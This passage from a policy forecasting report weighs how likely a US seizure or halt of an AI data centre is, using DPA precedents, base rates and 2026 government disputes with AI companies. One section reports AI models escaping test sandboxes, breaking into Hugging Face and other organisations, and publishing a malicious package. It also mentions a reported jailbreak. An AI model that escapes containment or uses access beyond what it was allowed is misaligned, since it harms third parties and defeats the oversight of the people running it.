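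An order to a data centre could look very similar. The board had also stopped civilian car production in early 1942, but the car factories switched to making weapons and military vehicles. Large gold mines mostly had to stand idle, so they are a better comparison for a site that officials want to switch off.

No owner sued the government over the order until 1950, five years after it ended. Several mining companies won in the Court of Claims, which found the order arbitrary and said they deserved compensation. The government put its possible liability at $30 million to $60 million. In June 1958 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that the order was not a taking. It reasoned that the government had never occupied or used the mines and had only wanted them to stop consuming equipment and labour.

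The case is less helpful to the government on whether an allocation law allows a closure at all. In the U.S. Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, Chief Judge Jones dissented from the decision to compensate the owners, but even he conceded that the direct order to close the mines was invalid because the statute did not authorise it. He thought the separate bans on using critical materials in the mines were valid and would have closed the mines anyway.

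Given that distinction, a careful official writing a DPA order today might ban the use of certain chips or scarce electricity to train a particular kind of model, rather than tell Oracle to close Abilene. As with a direct closure, officials would have to show what they were saving the chips or electricity for.

### Modern orders to stop or to keep running

In 2025 the Interior Department repeatedly stopped work on offshore wind farms. In April it halted Empire Wind, an 812 MW project near New York, for 33 days over environmental concerns that it did not disclose. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five*, the department reversed the order after a widely reported deal between the White House and New York's governor to support gas pipelines. In August the department stopped Revolution Wind, which was 80% complete, citing national security. A judge blocked that order a month later,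 and the government did not appeal.

On 22 December 2025 the department suspended five wind projects for 90 days, again citing national security. Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026) reports that all five developers had won injunctions by 2 February. The orders stopped work for 21 to 42 days. A judge refused Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind a temporary restraining order, then granted it an injunction on day 25, according to the National Wildlife Federation. Vineyard Wind waited 36 days and Sunrise Wind 42, based on the court dates in Mondaq's *Court Lifts Stop Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects*.

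Two of the five suspensions therefore lasted more than 30 days, even though the government lost every case. That 40% rate is slightly higher than the 30% chance suggested earlier for a poorly supported order against a data centre. However, some of the wind developers waited more than a week to sue, whereas an AI company losing millions of dollars a day would probably sue at once.

The department issued all of these orders under its rules for offshore leases, not under the DPA or emergency powers. Those rules apply because the federal government owns the seabed and rents it to the developers. Presidents have no comparable power over a private data centre campus in Texas or Indiana. The projects were also still under construction, so even the longest halt would not meet two of this forecast's conditions.

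An earlier offshore case is closer to a shutdown over a dangerous model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling at 33 sites in the Gulf of Mexico. A judge blocked the suspension after about four weeks, but in July the department issued a new one with a fuller explanation and kept it in place for three months. If a court blocked a shutdown after a serious AI accident, the president might likewise issue a new order with a fuller explanation and keep it in place.

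The Energy Department has used its emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act for much longer than a month, but it did so to keep power plants open. On 23 May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close eight days later, to stay available. It has renewed the order about every 90 days. Michigan Public's *Michigan coal power plant, set to close more than a year ago* (2026) reported that the fifth extension would run to at least 14 November 2026, about 540 days after the first order.

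The orders have cost electricity customers more than $230 million, according to a Sierra Club estimate reported by Utility Dive. Opponents argue that the section covers only sudden and unexpected shortages, but an appeals court did not hear arguments about Campbell until May 2026, almost a year after the first order (WKAR, 2026). A series of 90-day emergency orders can therefore outlast a lawsuit. The administration defends the orders partly on the grounds that new AI data centres will need the electricity, so it is unlikely to use the same authority to switch those data centres off.

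The DPA order most similar to the event in this forecast concerns an oil pipeline. On 13 March 2026 the Energy Secretary directed Sable Offshore to restart the Santa Ynez oil field and pipeline system in California. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) cites the armed forces' dependence on foreign oil as a reason. Oil began to flow the next day, according to Offshore Engineer's *Sable Offshore Restarts Santa Ynez Pipeline After Trump Emergency Order*. California sued ten days after the order. The state claims that the order, titled "Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order", unlawfully overrides state law and a court-approved settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Trump Govt on Sable Pipeline Order* (2026).

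The Sable order aggressively applied the rarely used allocation power to a single named facility, which makes a DPA order to a data centre somewhat easier to imagine. But Sable wanted to pump oil and California was blocking it, so the order gave the company what it wanted. Oracle would have strong reasons to fight an order to shut down.

The best-known recent DPA order to a large manufacturer also required production. On 27 March 2020 President Trump directed officials to make General Motors accept federal contracts for ventilators and put them ahead of other work. The company was already preparing to build ventilators at a plant in Indiana. In April it signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines and finished the work in about five months. General Motors kept control of its plant throughout, so the order was neither a seizure nor a halt.

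| Order | Legal basis | Purpose | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2020 | DPA priority order | Make ventilators | About five months |
| Empire Wind, April 2025 | Offshore leasing law | Stop construction | 33 days |
| Campbell coal plant, from May 2025 | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Keep running | About 540 days by mid-November 2026 |
| Revolution Wind, August 2025 | Offshore leasing law | Stop construction | About a month |
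| Five wind projects, December 2025 | Offshore leasing law | Stop construction | 21 to 42 days |
| Sable pipeline, March 2026 | DPA allocation order | Restart | At least ten days |

In all of these cases, officials used the DPA and emergency powers to make facilities run. When they stopped work, they relied on the government's powers as a landlord, so none of these cases is a precedent for a DPA order to halt a data centre.

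### From counts to probabilities

Different ways of turning this record into a base rate give very different answers. The simplest applies Laplace's rule of succession to the 74 years since 1952, in which no seizure of this kind has occurred. The rule estimates the chance that an event will happen in the next period as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of past periods and s is the number in which the event happened. The extra terms keep the estimate above zero when the event has not happened yet.

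Seventy-four years contain about 68.3 periods of 13 months, so the chance for the next 13 months is 1 / 70.3, or 1.4%. They contain about 35.5 periods of 25 months, so the chance for the next 25 months is 1 / 37.5, or 2.7%. The Jeffreys estimate, (s + 0.5) / (n + 1), starts with more weight on the possibility that the event almost never happens, and its results are about half as large, at 0.7% and 1.4%.

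Adding the wartime years raises the rate a lot. A president began at least one new seizure in 14 of the 166 calendar years from 1861 to 2026, or about 8%. The wind-farm orders of April and December 2025 each stopped at least one project for more than 30 days. Counting those two episodes would also raise the rate, and Laplace's rule would then give a 4.3% probability for a 13-month period. A forecaster who looked only at the present administration would find two such episodes in less than two years and expect another soon.

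| Past events counted | Method | 13 months | 25 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures since 1952 (none in 74 years) | Jeffreys | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Seizures since 1952 (none in 74 years) | Laplace | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| The same, plus two wind-farm episodes | Laplace | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Seizures since 1861 (new ones in 14 of 166 years) | Observed rate | 9% | 17% |
| Wind-farm halts since January 2025 (two episodes) | Observed rate | 69% | 89% |

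The last row is a fair estimate of how likely this administration is to stop some large private project for a month, but a very poor one for this question, because the halts it counts depended on federal leases. The fourth row averages the Second World War, when seizures were common, with seven decades in which there were none, so the average is wrong for both periods.

A major war is better treated as a separate scenario. If mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War had a 1% chance of happening in the next 13 months, and a 30% chance of then leading to the seizure of a frontier data centre, it would add only 0.3 percentage points to the probability. Smaller wars should add less, since presidents have fought several since 1952 without seizing a plant.

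The record since 1952 is therefore the best starting point. The steel ruling has applied throughout that period, and almost all of it falls after Congress removed the DPA's requisition power. The period also includes many kinds of crisis, from oil shocks to a pandemic. But the true rate could be somewhat higher than these estimates. At 4% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no seizures in 74 years.

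The record also covers every factory, mine and railway in the country, while only about ten data centres qualify here, so the estimate should be lower. But few industries have worried or interested the government as much as AI has this year, and the Sable order shows that officials are willing to stretch the DPA, so the estimate should also be raised. Both corrections are hard to measure and at least partly offset each other, so a reasonable base rate is about 1% for the 13 months to the start of 2028 and 2% for the 25 months to the end of that year.

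## Threats and orders against AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA), tried to shut it out of government and defence work, and later issued an order that led the company to withdraw two of its most capable models for almost three weeks. According to a news report that the Pentagon denies, defence officials also considered using the Act to pressure Nvidia. These episodes are the most direct evidence of how this administration treats AI companies that displease it, although the government did not seize or close a data centre in any of them.

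### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials wanted Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The limits existed only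 in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use.

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

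At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. He added that if the company was unhelpful during those months, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply". Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, also on social media, and forbade companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

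Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, probably because he had other suppliers. He had told Amodei that many of them had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A DPA order would have left him relying on an unwilling supplier and defending a lawsuit over largely untested law.

His ban on doing business with Anthropic could have affected data centres. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and also sells cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, read literally, would have forced it to choose between its military contracts and Anthropic. If Amazon had dropped Anthropic, much of the campus might have stood idle for weeks while Amazon looked for new customers. But New Carlisle kept serving Anthropic, and a federal judge blocked the ban after 27 days.

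Some of Anthropic's government work stopped. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Claude and issued "stop-work" orders to the company. The orders covered work for this one customer and did not apply to any data centre.

### The lawsuits over the designation

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

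Anthropic won its section 3252 case in California. Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and both social-media directives on 26 March, and the government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied the statute to it even though it did not meet the statutory definition of a risk.

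Lin relied heavily on officials' behaviour. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Like Rozenshtein, Lin thought the DPA threat contradicted the designation. Threatening a company with the DPA may therefore make a different measure harder to defend later.

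Thayer (2026) offered a reasonable defence of the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

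The D.C. Circuit was much more receptive to that argument. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion 2–1. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

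The judges disagreed mainly about whether a company can be a supply-chain risk without meaning any harm. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, which is very different from openly enforcing the terms of a contract.

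On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Lin's August ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided its case, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that a government appeal was likely. Her ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and the technology news site MeriTalk reported that the department was still moving to other suppliers.

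The earlier estimate was that courts would take 10 to 25 days to act on an order to a data centre. Lin issued her injunction within that range, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to decide an emergency motion, and by then 35 days had passed since Anthropic received notice of its exclusion. Judges would probably act faster if a whole site were idle. But the D.C. Circuit gave little weight to one company's financial losses during a conflict, and the government could use the same reasoning to defend a closure.

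The designation met two of the forecast's five conditions. A federal official imposed it, and the exclusion under the 2018 law has lasted more than nine months. But it applied to a supplier's products, not a data centre, it was neither a seizure nor a halt, and it was based on procurement law, not the DPA or an emergency power.

If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, the government still would not have seized or halted a data centre for more than 30 days. He wanted the same model on different terms, and Amazon and Anthropic's other cloud partners would have kept running their chips as before. A threat to use the DPA against an AI company is therefore weaker evidence for this forecast than it first appears.

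### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not apply to the company's other models.

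CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no quick way to separate them from everyone else. If the order had covered only people abroad, Anthropic could have blocked most of them by location. An internet address may show that a user is in Boston, but it does not show the user's nationality. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people, including employees of business customers whom it had never dealt with directly. Until it could do that, the only safe way to comply was to disable both models for everyone.

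The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). If developers build such checks, a similar order in 2027 might leave a model running for Americans. Officials who wanted a full shutdown would then need a tool other than export controls.

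The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards against misuse. The method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

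This account comes only from the company, and officials may have known more than they told it. But Anthropic argued persuasively that a standard of recalling every model with a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company obeyed anyway. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

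The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns and working with Anthropic (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Full access to both models returned on 1 July. The order had lasted 18 days and would have had to stay in force through 13 July to meet the 30-day condition.

The June order came from the federal government, but it did not clearly meet any of the other conditions. It closed no data centre, did not last more than 30 days, and has an uncertain legal basis. Anthropic says the unpublished letter cited "national security authorities", which could include the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the more likely basis is ordinary export-control law, which would not count.

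The ban on foreign employees suggests another way to interfere with AI development. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. If officials issued a similar order about a model still in training, the developer might have to take some staff off the project. The training run would probably slow or stop, but the data centre could still do other work.

### The reported talks about Nvidia

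Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November. The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and other Pentagon leaders had discussed threatening to use the DPA to press the board to reinstate Huang. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026). A defence official told Cook that the conversations "never happened" and that none of the three officials named in the report had made such a proposal.

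Both the report and the denial rely on unnamed people. The discussions probably took place in some form, since the Post had three sources for them and the Pentagon had an obvious reason to deny them. But the Post reported a discussion among officials, not an adopted plan.

The DPA does not let the president choose a private company's chief executive, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out. The idea was to threaten Nvidia with something the Act does allow. An administration official told the Post that the government could force the company to shift production to less profitable military projects. Officials without clear power to close a data centre could use the same tactic. They might threaten Oracle with a priority order for most of Abilene's chips and offer to drop it if OpenAI paused a training run. The pause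 could meet the loose criteria but not the strict ones.

In the end the administration relied on persuasion. Trump said he had convinced the board to bring Huang back. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on other news reports, reports that Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped assure the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a national security threat. The episode met none of the five conditions because officials never issued an order.

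### Growing coercion or lesser tools

These events could mean that the government is increasingly willing to coerce AI companies and may eventually do so by seizing or closing a data centre. They could instead mean that officials have little reason to do that, because quicker and milder tools usually get them what they want.

The evidence for growing coercion is mostly that officials readily turned to strong measures. Trump banned Anthropic's technology before the company's deadline had passed and four days before Hegseth signed the formal determination. In June the Commerce Department forced a widely used product off the market without explaining the danger in writing. If the Nvidia report is right, the Pentagon's leaders then considered using a defence-supply law to influence who ran a private company. That would mean officials' aims had widened from contract terms to model security and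 then to a company's leadership.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling may encourage officials to go further. CCIA warns that the decision turns a law against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, saying that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In October Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders that its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). That warning is weak evidence, because companies list almost every risk they can think of in IPO filings.

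But the measures have not become steadily harsher. The most sweeping, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, came first and lasted 27 days. The June order lasted 18 days, and officials never acted on the idea they reportedly discussed in November. The administration resumed working with Anthropic within weeks of the February break, and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September.

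There is stronger evidence that the government would use measures short of seizing or halting a data centre. The table lists what officials wanted from AI companies and how they tried to get it, including the June request that OpenAI delay a model release.

| What officials wanted | What they used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude without limits on military use | A DPA threat, then exclusion from contracts | Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers |
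| No foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An export-control letter | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within about a day |
| A later release for an OpenAI model | A request | OpenAI delayed the release under protest |
| Huang's return to Nvidia | Persuasion, and reportedly talk of using the DPA | The board reinstated him |

Officials got what they wanted in three of the four cases without issuing a DPA order. In the fourth, they made their only known direct DPA threat to a company, and the company did not change its position. The June letter took two leading models out of use worldwide within about a day. A DPA order to close the data centres running those models would have been slower and easier to challenge in court. It would also have affected chip owners, landlords and other customers.

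Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the lesser tools worked partly because of favourable circumstances. The Pentagon could do without Claude because OpenAI was willing to supply a replacement. The June letter worked because Anthropic obeyed at once and because the danger, as officials apparently saw it, came from people using the models. An export order would do much less to stop a company from training a dangerous model with American staff. Excluding a company from contracts does not give the government any compute.

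A DPA order to an AI company seems noticeably more likely than it did a year ago, because officials have threatened one and have probably discussed another. The chance of a seizure or halt lasting more than 30 days has risen much less, because the most likely DPA order is still a demand for priority service, and officials who want to restrict a model have found an easier way to do it.

If the full D.C. Circuit rejects the exclusion of Anthropic, the Pentagon will lose one of its milder ways of punishing a company that refuses its terms. Some officials might then give up, but others might reconsider using the Defense Production Act.

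## Why a president might order it, and why not

In 2026 officials usually got what they wanted from AI companies without seizing or closing anything. Five kinds of event could make a president want to go further: a war, especially over Taiwan; an AI system that causes or nearly causes serious harm; a company refusing a government demand; the theft of a model or foreign control of a site; and an electricity emergency. In most of these cases, seizing or closing a data centre would be a poor way to get what the government needed, or the need would pass within a month.

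### War over Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a Chinese blockade or invasion would cut off the supply of new ones. Chips already in American data centres would become almost irreplaceable. The Pentagon would want more of them for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber defence, probably for much longer than 30 days.

But the Pentagon might not need a whole site, because most of this work is running finished models, which it could spread across many sites. Spreading the work out would also be safer, since moving it to Abilene would give an enemy one very valuable target. Clancy and Naugle (2026) argue in *AI Sovereignty* that countries may weaken a rival's AI by attacking the resources behind it, and cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres.

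The government would have a much better reason to take a whole campus if it wanted to train its own model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Such a project could need the largest sites for years, and it would have to bring in the private developers. Most would probably sign a contract, since few executives would want to refuse the military during a war with China.

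A smaller war would create much less pressure. During this year's conflict with Iran, President Trump used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to rebuild weapon stocks, but he did not take over a data centre.

### An AI system that causes serious harm

After a serious AI accident, the government would want to stop the model, find out what went wrong and prevent a repeat. The best evidence of how officials would do this comes from the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

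On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The attack involved more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

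The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

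Anthropic later found a fourth case. In September it concluded that its models had acted recklessly and explained away signs that their targets were real, although they never tried to hide their actions. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems too.

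The government's response was mild. On 23 July the White House was "monitoring" the OpenAI incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). A week later House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent OpenAI a letter questioning how carefully it secured its test environments. In early August the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Developers would give the government and its partners up to 30 days with a new model before release (박, 2026, *출시 전 30일간 검증"…백악관, AI기업과 '해킹 방지' 방안 비공개 논의*). Trump had ordered work on the tests in June, so they were only partly a response to the break-ins.

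Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The White House had still not published its testing framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is no public sign that the administration considered closing a data centre.

This restraint is only moderate evidence against a future halt, because the break-ins did limited damage. A model that disabled hospitals or a power grid would put a president under far more pressure. More break-ins also seem likely. In Anthropic's simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

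But closing a data centre would have achieved little in these cases. The hacking at Hugging Face had ended eight days before OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. Anthropic had also stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, without a government order.

A halt would make more sense if the harm was continuing or officials expected the same model to cause it again. Even then, closing one site would not stop a model that was also running elsewhere. Officials would have a better reason to close a site if they wanted to stop a dangerous training run, because a large run may depend on a single campus.

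The danger could easily last more than a month, since investigations are slow. METR, an independent evaluator, has an initial eight-week agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents. But the government could ban the model or the training run and let the data centre use its chips for other work. After two fatal crashes, American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months, but they did not close Boeing's factories. A similar response to an AI accident would not meet the forecast's conditions.

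### A company that refuses

When a company refuses a demand, the government usually wants access to its model on different terms, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Seizing a data centre would be a poor way to get that access. If officials took over the New Carlisle data centre, they would control Amazon's chips, but they would still need a usable copy of Claude and people who knew how to run it. A halt would be even less useful, because it would make the model harder to get.

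A president could still use a halt to punish or threaten a company, and such disputes can last for months. But the government has easier ways to punish a company, and judges would be suspicious of an order that looked like retaliation.

The case for compulsion would be much stronger if the company had something no one else could supply. If one developer had the only model able to find critical flaws in Chinese weapons software and refused to share it, the government could not go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused. It would probably first order the developer to provide the model, and take over a site only if that failed.

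### Theft and foreign control

The White House has accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models. The groups use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract information from the models, according to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*. To stop this, developers need to find and block the accounts. Closing the data centre would also cut off every legitimate customer.

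If spies were copying a model's weights, officials would want to disconnect the site immediately. But they would probably need only a few days to secure it, and once the weights were abroad, closing the site would not recover them. A closure of more than 30 days would make sense mainly if the spies had tampered with the hardware, because inspecting or replacing equipment across a campus the size of Abilene could take months.

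Section 721 of the DPA addresses foreign control of a site by letting the president block or undo foreign acquisitions that threaten national security. In May 2024 President Biden used it to make a Chinese-owned company sell a cryptocurrency mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and remove equipment from the site. That is a closer precedent for closing a computing site than most DPA orders. But American companies own the largest AI data centres, and forcing a foreign investor to sell a stake in one would not require anyone to switch off the chips.

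### An electricity emergency

In a severe power shortage, closing a data centre could free up the electricity the government needed, because a single campus like New Carlisle can use as much as a large city.

Most electricity shortages come from heatwaves, cold spells or equipment failures and last for hours or days, which is too short to meet the 30-day condition. A longer one might follow an attack that destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. Officials would then probably ration electricity among many customers, and a data centre with its own generators might keep running. If they did close one under the Energy Department's emergency authority, the closure would meet only the loose criteria.

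### Whether milder tools are enough

The main argument against expecting a seizure or halt runs as follows:

1. The government can get compute, access or restraint through contracts, voluntary commitments or export-control letters.
2. These tools are quicker and safer for the government than seizing or halting a data centre.
3. The government will therefore rarely need to seize or halt one.

Renting is the easiest way for the government to get compute, because cloud companies want to sell it. The Defense Department's Defense Production Act funding request for 2027 is almost as large as the capital cost of the whole Abilene campus. Unless a war made chips extremely scarce, the Pentagon could rent a great deal of computing time before it needed to compel anyone to provide it.

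The best evidence that companies will accept restraint voluntarily is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

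On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines. Each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will also aim to have a board committee review its compliance by then.

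The accord supports the argument, but not very strongly. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The companies agreed to monitor their models and fix problems, which is much easier than stopping a profitable model because an official asks. Amazon and Oracle, which own the chips at New Carlisle and Abilene, did not sign.

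Direct requests provide better evidence. OpenAI protested but delayed a release in June. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration seems to treat a request as its normal first step.

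The clearest weakness in the argument is that a company can refuse a request. But a refusal makes a seizure likely only if the government cannot go to another supplier or rely on an export letter. The government could also give up without getting what it wanted, as governments often do.

Milder tools are less clearly quicker when a system must be stopped within hours. Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, thinks companies should ask whether they can spot an AI in their network and shut it down fast (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). The developer's engineers could normally act faster than any federal agency, but they might disagree about the danger, or a model might have compromised the tools they needed. OpenAI's models had already reached credentials from its security monitoring tool.

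In such an emergency, officials might go straight to the company running the data centre. The company might even ask for a DPA order, because the Act would protect it from its customer's claims for damages. A president could therefore issue an order even to a company that was willing to cooperate. However, the order would count only if the site stayed closed for more than 30 days. By then, the developer would have had weeks to fix the problem or convince officials that the chips could safely be used for something else.

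Milder tools are also safer for the government because it lacks the staff to run a frontier site. The Energy Department's national laboratories operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but these draw tens of megawatts, while Abilene's computing equipment can draw 824. After a seizure, the government would have to keep the existing engineers, much as President Truman kept the steel companies' managers in 1952. If key engineers resigned, it might not be able to use the site properly. Staffing is a much smaller obstacle to a halt, since the operator could shut down the machines and officials would only have to check that they stayed off.

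The government's reliance on these companies' models is a stronger reason not to order a halt. When Trump banned Anthropic's technology, he gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace it. A sudden closure could disrupt agencies that had no replacement ready. In a war, though, the same reliance could make officials more willing to take control of a site to make sure the models kept running.

A president might not choose milder tools even if they would work. Truman had a milder legal option when he seized the steel mills. After a deadly AI accident, a president might want to close a data centre because voters would see it as decisive action.

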